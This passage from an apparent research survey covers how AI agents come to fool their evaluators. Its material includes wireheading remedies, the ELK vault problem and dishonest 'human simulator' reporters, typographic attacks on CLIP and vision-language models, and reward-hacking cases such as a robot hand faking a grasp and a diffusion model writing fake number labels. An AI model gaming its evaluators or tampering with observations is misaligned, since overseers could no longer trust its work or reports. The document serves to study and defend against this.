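Hibbard's remedy is for the agent to score its beliefs about the world instead of its observations. He arrived at it partly by introspection. When his dogs are out of sight, he still cares whether they are happy, and he judges this from his mental model of where they are and what they are doing. When he watches a film, his observations are false in a sense, but they update his model of make-believe worlds, not his model of the real one.

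The agent first learns a model of its environment. Out of all the candidate models, it selects the one that best combines a good fit to its history with a high prior probability, which in Hibbard's scheme favors short programs. Call this model q. The utility of a history h is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible sequence of internal states of the model, meaning one account of what has been going on in the world. P(z | h, q) is the probability of that account given everything the agent has done and observed, and u_q(h, z) is how good it would be if true. The sum runs over all the accounts.

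The history has to include actions as well as observations. An agent that has just programmed its box to show a strawberry can then work out that the image is not evidence of a strawberry, so the image adds nothing to its utility.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the world contains a hidden bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent must predict the bit's value at the next step. It observes the bit through a single channel, but it can also override the channel to show any value the agent chooses.

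If the agent's utility depended on the channel, the agent could guarantee a perfect score by naming "true" and using the override to make the channel show "true" every time. Hibbard instead specifies the goal in terms of the environment variable behind the channel. The agent can discover this variable by experimenting. If it overrides the channel for a step or two and then stops, the channel returns to its previous value, so something else must have been storing that value.

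With the override off, the agent can predict three of every four steps and must guess the other, for an average utility of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the override permanently on, it soon loses track of the bit and can only guess, which gives 0.5. So it leaves the override off, because its utility depends on accurate beliefs and it needs its observations to keep them accurate.

This incentive depends on the world being partly unpredictable. Hibbard points out that in a fully deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so blocking its sensors wouldn't change its utility.

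He also considers whether an agent might rewrite its utility function so that delusion becomes worthwhile. He proves that it won't if it changes itself only for a strict improvement and the environment can't read or alter its program. The agent judges any proposed change by its current utility function, so it has no reason to adopt the new one.

### What the specification has to pick out

Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates his approach with two examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid delusion. He also notes that the designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's contents directly. Instead, they write a specification, such as "the environment variable that is observed", which the agent must later match to something in the model. If the match fails, the agent either fails too or keeps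 looking.

For chess, designers can supply the whole model in advance. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't write a model-based utility function. The physical world falls between these extremes, and Hibbard expects designers to know enough about it to write workable specifications. He suggests these could include text, images, sounds, animations or tables of numbers. Designers could specify a person by a name and address, a physical description and some photographs.

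That brings back the problem the remedy was meant to solve. Suppose the designers specify a strawberry with 50 photographs. The agent's model correctly includes a strawberry in the fridge and a screen displaying one. Both resemble the photographs, and the screen may resemble them more closely. If the matching procedure selects the screen, the agent will pursue an image even though its model of the world is entirely accurate. Hibbard assumes some algorithm will do the matching and doesn't discuss how it would work, so his result doesn't address Yudkowsky's pointing argument.

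In his 2013 note, Hibbard adds that the agent needs an accurate model. He doesn't consider this a special weakness, because an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems, like someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This argument is reasonable for gross errors but less convincing for good replicas, because an agent could model nearly everything very well and still mistake a toy apple for a real one.

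A further obstacle, according to Everitt and Hutter (2016) in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, is that the utility function has to work on the agent's internal description of the world, which its designers may not be able to read if the agent is a neural network. Everitt and Hutter therefore still use rewards to tell the agent what to do, but their agent treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximize that function, not the rewards.

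To stop the agent from manufacturing the evidence, they restrict its choice of actions. For each state that an action might lead to, the agent predicts both the reward it will observe, even if its sensor is corrupt, and the reward it would expect if rewards always reflected the state's true utility. The agent may take the action only if the two predictions agree for every such state.

Suppose a chess agent can receive a reward of −1, 0 or 1 and doesn't know which positions are wins, so its second prediction gives each reward a probability of one third. If an action would jam its sensor at 1, the first prediction gives 1 a probability close to 100%. Because the predictions disagree, the agent is not allowed to take the action. Everitt and Hutter compare such an action to deciding to look in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

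They prove that the restricted agent has no incentive to corrupt its reward, but they leave open how to reliably build an agent whose two predictions agree in ordinary situations. Their model also doesn't cover a judge who is fooled, for example by a photograph, because the judge always observes the true state of the world and any corruption happens afterward, on the way to the agent.

### Fake diamonds on the camera lens

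Everitt and colleagues give a more general way to tell whether an agent has a reason to interfere with its observations. They draw the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamond-shaped nodes are rewards, and round nodes are everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

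In this framework, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase its observed reward. This requires a path of arrows in the diagram from a decision, through the event, to a reward. If no such path runs through tampering, the agent has no instrumental goal to tamper. A path doesn't prove that the agent has this goal, because an arrow only means that an influence is possible.

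The main example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds, which the agent pushes by walking into them. In the basic version, the agent's reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. In the version with input tampering, the agent and the reward function receive the same observation, which covers only four tiles to the agent's upper right.

Two special tiles let the agent corrupt this view. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to "little pictures" that the agent tapes to its camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear. The agent gets the highest observed reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without having to push a real diamond anywhere.

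The diagram for this version contains the following path:

action → how observations relate to diamonds → observation → reward

Some changes to the relationship between the environment and the agent's inputs are harmless, as when the agent turns its head. Input tampering moves that relationship outside the range that the designers intended.

An agent that shares a sensor with its reward function has some reason not to block that sensor, because the agent would lose information it may need. Everitt and colleagues note that this deterrent disappears if the two have separate sensors. Most cases in which an AI might fool a human judge involve separate sensors, so the AI could put a screen in front of the judge's camera without blocking its own view.

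Their first remedy is to base rewards on the full history of actions and observations. If some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, a reward function can reward the agent only for acting that way. In the grid, the agent could be rewarded only for moving one step up, one step right and then stopping. A suitable reward function therefore exists, but it isn't much use, since anyone who knew the right actions could program them directly.

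The second remedy develops Hibbard's idea by giving the reward function the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. In the grid, the agent starts with a clear view and can clear it again later, so keeping track of where the real diamonds are helps a system predict future observations. A reward function that uses those beliefs can ignore the fakes.

This works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal how the task is going, because otherwise its beliefs won't contain that information. The reward function also has to interpret the beliefs correctly, and their format can change. An agent that is 90% confident in the first of two possibilities might represent this as (0.9, 0.1), but after further training it might use (0.1, 0.9) for the same belief. A reward function designed for the old format would then reward the opposite behavior.

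An agent that plans around such changes may resist updates to its predictive model in order to prevent them. Everitt and colleagues avoid this with an agent that plans as if its current model will choose all its future actions. They show that, if the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions, this agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model. It could still get undeserved rewards by entering belief states that the reward function evaluates incorrectly.

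A belief-based reward could in principle handle replicas as well as pictures. If the agent pushes a piece of glass into the goal area and knows that it is glass, its beliefs include that fact, but finding it among them is difficult.

### The vault and the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with their vault problem, in which people rely on a camera to check that a diamond is safe. A learned predictor uses the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

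Suppose one sequence ends with a screen in front of the camera, displaying the diamond, while a thief takes the real one. The predicted footage looks fine. A predictor that didn't represent the screen in some form would have predicted an empty pedestal, so this one must represent it. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the system to report it.

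The first proposal is to train a reporter, an additional part of the network that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply training answers only when they are confident about what happened, so they might use examples in which a weaker AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. The hope is that the reporter will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

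To examine this hope, the authors assume that the predictor and the people both reason with a network of connected variables. The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human network might have a single variable for the location of the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". Two quite different reporters could then give the right answers in training:

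- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It finds the point in space where the diamond is and reports which human description fits.
- The human simulator takes the predicted footage and works out what a person would conclude from watching it.

When the theft is obvious, the direct translator and the human simulator both report that the diamond is gone. When a screen hides the theft, the direct translator still reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is there. If the training data contain no hidden thefts, both reporters get a perfect score, and Christiano and colleagues don't think it is obvious which one training would produce.

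Labeling mistakes in the data favor the simulator, as the observer's mistakes favored the observer concept in the strawberry example. The simulator can reproduce the wrong labels, while training penalizes the direct translator when it answers those questions correctly.

Adding cameras would help, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" recommends having many independent sensors. It advises against depending on them, though, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. It also warns that it would be dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

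The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another strategy, which is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening. Two worlds can have identical camera footage even though the diamond is safe in one and, in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds because it relies only on the footage. However, a reporter could be sensitive without being honest if it varied its answers according to some unrelated difference between the worlds.

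### What the 2026 theorems prove

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) models the problem with causal influence diagrams. It defines a truthful answer as one that is correct, and an honest answer as the one the agent considers most likely. If a football referee trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time, and the linesman is wrong, the referee's decision is honest but not truthful.

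Their first theorem is that if an agent is sufficiently capable and its observations are enough to determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. This suggests that developers could teach honesty by rewarding correct answers, as long as they can tell which answers are correct.

The second theorem covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes, cases where the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose an agent can tell from its data that a screen is in front of the camera, and 90% of the time, evaluators who watch that kind of footage say that the diamond is present. The agent gets a reward of 1 for agreeing with the evaluator and 0 otherwise. Saying the diamond is present earns 0.9 on average, while the honest answer, that it is absent, earns 0.1. Every agent that maximizes this reward will therefore give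 the dishonest answer. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human.

Random mistakes don't have this effect. If evaluators give the wrong verdict on a random 10% of questions, whatever the footage shows, the honest answer still earns 0.9. The theorem also uses a strict definition of honesty, under which a single dishonest answer makes an agent dishonest. An agent that is dishonest by this definition could still answer honestly wherever the evaluator is right.

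The impossibility theorem in the title assumes a better evaluator, who makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. Its proof compares the goal of saying what is most likely to be true with the goal of saying what the evaluator will conclude. The two goals lead to the same answers throughout training and differ only where the evaluator makes mistakes. An agent with the second goal therefore performs perfectly in training, and a training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform perfectly may produce it.

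The theorem proves that dishonesty is possible under these conditions, but it doesn't establish how likely it is. The result depends mainly on the condition of indifference, which real training methods may not meet. They have inductive biases, just as image classifiers do, and may favor one kind of reporter over the other. Evidence that they favor the direct translator would be good news and consistent with the theorem. So would the success of methods that examine an agent's internal workings, because the theorem covers only strategies that depend solely on behavior.

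Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world using the same variables. This excludes the mismatch between descriptions such as points in space and "inside the vault", which Christiano and colleagues consider crucial to the problem. The first two theorems also require that the agent's answer doesn't affect its score by changing the world. They therefore apply to a system that answers questions about a vault, but not directly to one that also operates it.

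### Whether the diamond appears for the normal reason

Examining the predictor itself might avoid the need for an honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes starting with cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Researchers would look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce that appearance. For each new prediction that the diamond will appear, they would check whether the same explanation applies.

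For example, the diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because light is reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames. The image stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. The normal explanation no longer holds, and it wouldn't hold even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom, because the original arrangement of atoms didn't stay in place. The test is therefore stricter than any check of the object's appearance, however many cameras there are.

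The center also suggests a simple test. A diamond sits on a pressure plate in a grid, with two cameras pointed at it. The cameras detect only color and the plate detects only weight. A robot can push the diamond and some rocks around for 200 steps. Then a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. A model learns to predict the three sensor readings. The challenge is to distinguish plans that keep the diamond in place from plans that put diamond-colored objects in front of the cameras and something of the right weight on the plate. Researchers have since built measurement-tampering benchmarks that test trained models on related problems.

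The center expects ordinary training to solve this grid fairly easily, because there is little reason to think a human simulator would be simpler to learn there than a direct translator. Solving it by checking explanations would be harder. The proposal doesn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and even with one, researchers would have to find explanations for the behavior of large networks. The center thinks there is a good chance that finding them will be impossible.

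## Experiments in which image classifiers accept a written label for the object

The formal models show when an agent would gain by fooling an evaluator, but they assume that some depiction will work. Experiments with image classifiers test that assumption, usually with a word on a piece of paper as the depiction.

### How CLIP picks a class

Much of this research concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI announced in January 2021. One of its two networks converts an image into a list of numbers, and the other converts text into a list of the same length. Each list defines an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The similarity between an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

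In *Not What You Asked For*, a study of household robots, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) explain how CLIP learned to place images and text in one space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web, each paired with a text. Training increased each image's similarity to its own text and reduced its similarity to the other texts in the batch.

CLIP works as a classifier without further training. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", and CLIP compares the photograph with every description and chooses the closest. The user can add a class by writing another description.

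A standard formula turns the similarities into probabilities. If sᵢ is the similarity between the image and description i, and k is a scaling factor, then

p(i) = exp(k × sᵢ) / Σ exp(k × sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the descriptions. Suppose k is 100, and a photograph of a plain apple has a similarity of 0.28 to "apple" and 0.20 to "iPod". The scaled scores are 28 and 20, so "apple" is e⁸, or about 2,980, times as probable as "iPod" and gets 99.97% of the probability between the two.

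Now someone tapes a note to the apple with "iPod" written on it. CLIP produces a single arrow for the whole picture, including the writing, and the writing pulls that arrow toward the description "a photo of an iPod". Suppose the similarities become 0.24 for "apple" and 0.30 for "iPod". The scaled scores are now 24 and 30, and

p(iPod) = e³⁰ / (e²⁴ + e³⁰) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶) ≈ 99.75%

These similarities are made up but realistic. In Iranmanesh and Liu's simulated homes, the object the robot was looking for scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25.

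The label only has to put "iPod" slightly ahead, because the scaling factor turns small gaps in score into large differences in probability. A gap of 0.01 gives the leading class 73%. The label can therefore work even if the apple is still visible and the picture doesn't look much like an iPod. This makes a probability of 99% a poor guide to whether the classifier has found the object or only its name.

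### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for the cause inside CLIP by examining its neurons, the internal units whose outputs rise when an image contains a particular thing. Some neurons responded to the same subject in very different forms. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, one neuron responded to a picture of a spider, to the written word "spider", and to the comic-book character Spider-Man, whether drawn or in costume. In the summary, OpenAI compares it to a neuron that researchers had found in the human brain fifteen years earlier, which responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

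This kind of abstraction is very useful for recognition. A classifier that responds only to the texture and colors of a photographed spider will miss a cartoon spider or a statue of one. CLIP did better than earlier systems on difficult test sets that included sketches, cartoons and statues. Its training probably encouraged this abstraction, since the text next to a photograph, drawing or poster about spiders is likely to include the word "spider".

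The same abstraction causes the error when someone wants the object itself. If a neuron responds to both spiders and the word "spider", and the later calculation uses that neuron as evidence for the class "spider", the word alone can supply that evidence. OpenAI calls the ability to generalize across "the literal and the iconic" a possible double-edged sword. Yudkowsky's remark about the Mona Lisa applies here too. Someone sorting pictures by subject would want a drawing of a spider filed under "spider", and CLIP learned from a similar task.

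Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and Chelsea Voss confirmed that written words could fool it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* includes a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" overlaid eight times, for which CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A handwritten note on a real apple also fooled the classifier.

In another of their examples, a neuron associated with finance responded to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and dollar signs drawn over an image of a poodle led CLIP to classify it as a piggy bank. Dollar signs stand for money, but they don't depict or name a piggy bank, so this case is closer to a loose association than to a depiction accepted in place of the thing depicted.

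Later that month, Noever and Noever (2021) tested many variations in *Reading Isn't Believing* and described CLIP as tending to "read first, look later". CLIP classified an apple labeled "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence. The label "beetle", which wasn't one of the available classes, also produced "bee". A small "bike" written on a picture of a Model T Ford made CLIP less confident but didn't change its answer, while larger labels did change it. In one test, misspelling the label by one letter was enough for CLIP to classify the image by the picture instead. The researchers built these individual examples by hand, so they show that written labels can mislead CLIP but give little idea of how often.

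Stanislav Fort ran a more systematic test, which the Alignment Newsletter describes. He added the correct class name to every image in a standard test set, so that a picture of a deer carried the word "deer". CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. CLIP therefore uses the writing as evidence of what the image shows, and it is very good evidence as long as whoever writes the labels is honest.

### Whether CLIP can tell a label from an object

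Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, objected to saying that CLIP "thinks it is looking at an iPod". In the test, CLIP had to complete a caption such as "an image of" with a single class from a fixed list. CLIP might represent the image as an apple with a piece of paper saying "iPod" on it and still have no way to express that. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the problem had already been solved, citing demonstrations in which better descriptions of the classes greatly reduced the error. He thought CLIP deserved credit for reading the note.

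Suppose we add a third option to the earlier calculation, "a photo of an apple with a note that says iPod", and its similarity to the photograph is 0.33. The scaled scores are now 24 for "apple", 30 for "iPod" and 33 for the new description, which gets 95.2% of the probability. "iPod" gets 4.7% and "apple" gets about 0.01%. The image's arrow hasn't moved, and "iPod" won before because it was the better of two poor descriptions.

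Studies of CLIP's internal calculations also support Shah. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) put the name of one class on a picture of another, then trained simple readouts, called probes, on each layer of several CLIP models to identify either the object or the word. Information about the object built up gradually across layers, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probes identified the word more than 99% of the time. A small group of components carried most of this signal, and switching them off made the models less likely to classify a picture by the word written on it.

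Information about the object and about the writing can therefore be present together, and the user's request affects which one determines the answer. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that also takes an instruction about what to represent. It can represent either the object or the writing in the same picture, and an instruction to ignore the writing makes it less likely to misidentify the object.

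Some apparent errors may also come from an ambiguous question. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) adapts the Stroop test, a psychology experiment in which people see a color word, such as "blue", printed in ink of another color. The models answered the question "What color is the word in this image?" for 100 images, 90 of which had mismatched colors. They often gave the color the word named. That would be wrong if the question were about the ink, but the researchers deliberately chose a question that could refer to either the ink or the word's meaning.

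Shah's objection is right about what CLIP represents, but it is of limited help to someone who uses CLIP as an evaluator. If the program checks only whether "iPod" scores higher than "apple", the note passes regardless of what else CLIP's internal numbers contain. The smiley-face dispute raised the same problem. A user can add a description for apples with notes on them, but has to think of that case first. A general instruction to ignore writing is more practical, except when the task also requires reading.

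### Measuring the effect with handwritten notes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) measured how often classifiers go by the label instead of the object, which the early demonstrations hadn't established. It used 1,162 photographs of objects next to handwritten sticky notes. Each note names something unrelated to the object beside it. Nine people took the photographs on different phones, in homes, shops and streets. The collection includes 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases.

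The researchers made two altered copies of every photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the color of the note, leaving the note blank. In the other, they added the word back digitally. Comparing the handwritten version with the blank one isolates the effect of the writing, because the object, lighting and note are the same in both.

The researchers tested 99 CLIP-type models by checking whether each one rated the object's name or the word on the note as closer to the image. Handwritten words reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and digital words by 36. Larger notes lowered accuracy more. The number of parameters made no noticeable difference, but the training data did. Models with the same architecture scored from 68% to 92% on the handwritten notes, depending on the images and captions they were trained on.

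The researchers also tested larger vision-language models, which answer questions in words. These models chose between the same two options.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Digital word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of OpenAI's CLIP models | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
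| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Random guessing would get 50% of these questions right. The CLIP model in the first row did much worse on the handwritten notes, choosing the word over the object about two times in three.

All three LLaVA models also use that CLIP model to process images, which makes the comparison between them especially informative. The largest LLaVA model identified 85% of the objects, while the CLIP model alone identified only 34%. The image network's output must therefore retain enough information about the object for a better language model to use. LLaVA does have one advantage over CLIP alone, which is that it receives separate information about each part of the image instead of a single vector for the whole image. Larger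 models did not always do better, since a Llama model with 90 billion parameters scored 71%, well below the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA.

The two-option format makes SCAM a clean comparison, but the 26-point loss isn't an error rate for ordinary use, because the word on the note is always one of the two possible answers. In a warehouse that sorts only fruit, a note labeled "iPod" would match none of the classes and might have little effect.

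### A simulated robot that fetched the label

A wrong classification has further consequences when a robot acts on it. Iranmanesh and Liu studied this in simulated homes, where a robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. They put a sticker bearing the object's name, such as "cup", along the robot's expected route, closer to its starting point than the real object.

The researchers had to modify the robot to run this experiment. Its original object detector doesn't compare images with text in a shared space, and written words don't cause it to misidentify objects. They kept that detector for locating objects and added CLIP to identify them. For each object in view, CLIP compared a cropped image with the name of the goal. If the best-matching object scored at least about 0.28, the robot marked it on its map as the object to fetch.

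Without any stickers, the unmodified robot completed only 10 of 1,199 episodes, and in another 49 it did everything except put the object down correctly. Iranmanesh and Liu used just these 59 episodes, because in the others they couldn't have told whether the sticker or the robot's own limitations had caused a failure.

With the sticker present, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 episodes, or 67.8%. It picked up the sticker itself in 37 of these and a knife in the other three, because the sticker was visible behind the knife in the cropped image. In seven episodes, the robot then delivered the wrong object to the right place. In the 19 episodes where the sticker had no effect, its score never reached the threshold, usually because the robot saw it from a bad angle or something blocked the view.

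The mistake persisted because the robot stored it in its map. In some episodes, the robot recorded the sticker as the goal early on, explored for several more seconds, then returned to the recorded location and picked up the sticker without checking it again. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because the sticker scored in the same range as the real object, and a threshold above 0.30 would reject both.

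The 67.8% figure isn't a failure rate for household robots, because it comes from a small set of simulated episodes in which the researchers added a component to make the robot vulnerable and placed stickers to be easy to see. They had reason to choose CLIP, though, since other robotics systems use it to identify objects. Iranmanesh and Liu also fooled one of these, a navigation agent called EmbCLIP that other researchers had built. The experiment is good evidence that a single misread label can determine everything a robot of this design does afterward.

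However, nothing in the experiment was learning to exploit the label. Iranmanesh and Liu chose the word and where to put it, just as the SCAM photographers wrote their own notes and Goh and colleagues labeled their own apple. The sticker fooled the robot and earned it no reward. Such experiments can show that an evaluator accepts a word in place of an object, which must be true for an agent to profit from the mistake, but not whether training would lead an agent to discover the mistake or how long that would take. An image generator has, however, learned the same trick when a vision-language model supplied its reward.

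### How often labels fool newer models

Recent models mistake a written label for an everyday object much less often than CLIP did. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested four newer models on the handwritten SCAM images. GPT-4.1-mini chose the right object 99.1% of the time. Three smaller open-weight models, LLaVA-OneVision-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, scored 92.9%, 89.7% and 78.7%.

The models did far worse on 4,662 image-and-question pairs with misleading text that a vision-language model had written to suit each image. GPT-4.1-mini answered 54.8% of these correctly, and the three smaller models answered between 4.5% and 17.1%. An evaluator that ignores an unrelated word on a sticky note may still accept a more plausible false label.

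Lu and colleagues also tested whether the meaning of the text or its appearance caused the drop in accuracy. They took 600 images with misleading text from three collections and showed altered versions to two of the models. Average accuracy was 57.1% with the original text. Changes that kept the words readable, such as a different font or lower contrast, raised it to 64.6%. Removing the words or changing their meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for images without added text. These changes therefore recovered about 93% of the lost accuracy, which indicates that the labels, unlike adversarial noise, worked mainly through their meaning.

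*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026) tested more capable models on videos. In one set of questions, a model had to say what object a video showed while on-screen text named a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the answer in the text 1.5% of the time, Gemini 3.7 Flash 2.6%, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a much smaller model, 50.3%. When the question was about what could be heard, the on-screen text misled Gemini 3.7 Flash in 12.2% of cases.

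The rates were much higher on WorldSense, a benchmark of harder multiple-choice questions about videos, where the added text stated one of the wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that answer 41.0% of the time, up from 10.0% without the text, and Gemini 3.7 Flash chose it 56.7% of the time, up from 9.5%. Without the text, both models answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly. The higher rates could be because the text is closer to a false report than to a label on an object, or because the questions are harder to settle by looking.

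Written labels can also mislead vision-language models that judge whether a picture is genuine. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 to tell photographs from AI-generated images. They then added the word "REAL" to generated images and "FAKE" to photographs. Among images the model had first judged correctly, the added word reversed 19% to 51% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and 30% to 61% of Claude Sonnet 5's, depending on the image collection and the word. Random words reversed fewer than 9%.

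In a test of three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 200 images, the largest model was better than the smallest at judging unaltered images. But adding the word "FAKE" reversed 89% of the largest model's correct verdicts on photographs, compared with 57% for the smallest. In 42 of 48 comparisons, misleading additions succeeded more often when a model reasoned before answering than when it answered directly. In some cases, the models' written reasoning included the added text as evidence for the verdict.

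This seems to conflict with SCAM, where larger language models generally did better. The results probably differ because an apple remains plainly visible beside a sticky note, while the signs that an image is AI-generated can be very hard to see. Even without added text, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 recognized only about a third to a half of the generated images. The companies behind the larger models in these tests have all since released newer ones, which may do better. But the pattern suggests that good results with sticky notes and everyday objects don't carry over to evaluators that judge less visible things, such as whether a robot has tightened a screw properly.

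## Training experiments in which a model learns to show the evaluator what it wants to see

A person chose every misleading label in the classifier experiments, but training can produce the same kind of error without anyone choosing it. A simulated robot in 2017 and an image generator in 2023 each learned to satisfy an evaluator without doing what the researchers had asked for, because the evaluator's judgments determined the reward.

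### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way to train an agent without writing a formula for its goal. A person watches two video clips of the agent and picks the one closer to what they want. About 900 of these choices taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. They took less than an hour of the person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

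Nobody could judge all 70 hours, so a reward model fills in for the person. The details come from Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person compares them.
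3. Further training adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.

The reward model links rewards to choices with the formula

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips.

A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that on screen it appeared to be grasping it. This seems to be the hovering claw that Rogero's survey describes.

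The trick depended on the evaluators having a single view. A camera image shows how far left or right something is, but it shows distance only through clues such as size and shadow. If the hand stops five centimeters short of an object a meter from the camera, it looks about 5% larger than it would when touching the object, which is hard to notice in a two-second clip. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues typically answered within three to five seconds.

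The reward model then learns the evaluators' mistake. Suppose people prefer a real grasp to an obvious miss 95% of the time, and prefer the hovering hand to a miss just as often. The formula fits both results if the grasp and the hover each get about 2.9 more reward than the miss, since ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9. The policy therefore gets no more reward for grasping than for hovering, and hovering is probably easier to learn because the hand doesn't have to hold anything.

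To allow for human error, the method assumes a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which covers slips and lapses of attention. But everyone who watches the hovering hand sees the same misleading view, so their errors all favor the same clip. More comparisons from that camera would only reinforce the reward model's mistake. The system also selects pairs that several versions of the reward model score differently, so it might stop requesting comparisons of the hover once they all rate it highly.

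OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators estimate depth. The case meets the membership test because the pose looks like a grasp, the evaluators accepted it, and they would have rejected it if they had seen it from the side. OpenAI describes the case in only a few sentences and an animation, so we can't tell how often this happened.

### Eight turtles labeled as six

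Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used a program as the evaluator. They started with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each step. They treated each of the 50 steps in their version as an action and rewarded the model for the finished picture.

In one experiment, the prompts had the form "n animals", and the target was a picture with that number of animals in it. Each round of training for matching pictures to prompts went as follows:

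1. The generator made 256 images.
2. LLaVA, a vision-language model, wrote a short description of each image.
3. A program called BERTScore measured how well the description covered the meaning of the prompt, and this became the reward.
4. Training compared each reward with the recent average for the same prompt, and made the steps behind above-average images more likely.

Black and colleagues used BERTScore's recall, which matches each word of the prompt to the most similar word in the description and averages the similarities. Suppose the prompt is "six turtles" and LLaVA describes a picture of eight turtles as "a group of turtles". "Turtles" has a perfect match, with a similarity of 1. If the best match for "six" has a similarity of 0.5, the reward is 0.75.

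Suppose another picture of eight turtles has lettering at the top that looks a little like "six turtles", and LLaVA describes it as "six turtles", so the reward is 1. If recent images for this prompt averaged 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the picture without lettering scores half a standard deviation below average and the one with lettering scores two standard deviations above. Training therefore favors the lettering, and no step in the training loop counts the turtles.

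The generator learned to write text resembling the number in the prompt, and one of its images had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. Black and colleagues identified this as a typographic attack on LLaVA.

Using recall may have made the problem worse, because recall doesn't penalize extra words. Even if LLaVA had accurately described the picture as "cartoon turtles under the words six turtles", the generator would still have received a high reward, so a better vision-language model might not have prevented the failure.

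This case differs from the strawberry on the pedestal because the intended output was itself an image. The model was supposed to draw six turtles, but it wrote the number instead. It also misspelled the words. A person making a false label would have spelled them correctly, but training only had to produce lettering that raised the score.

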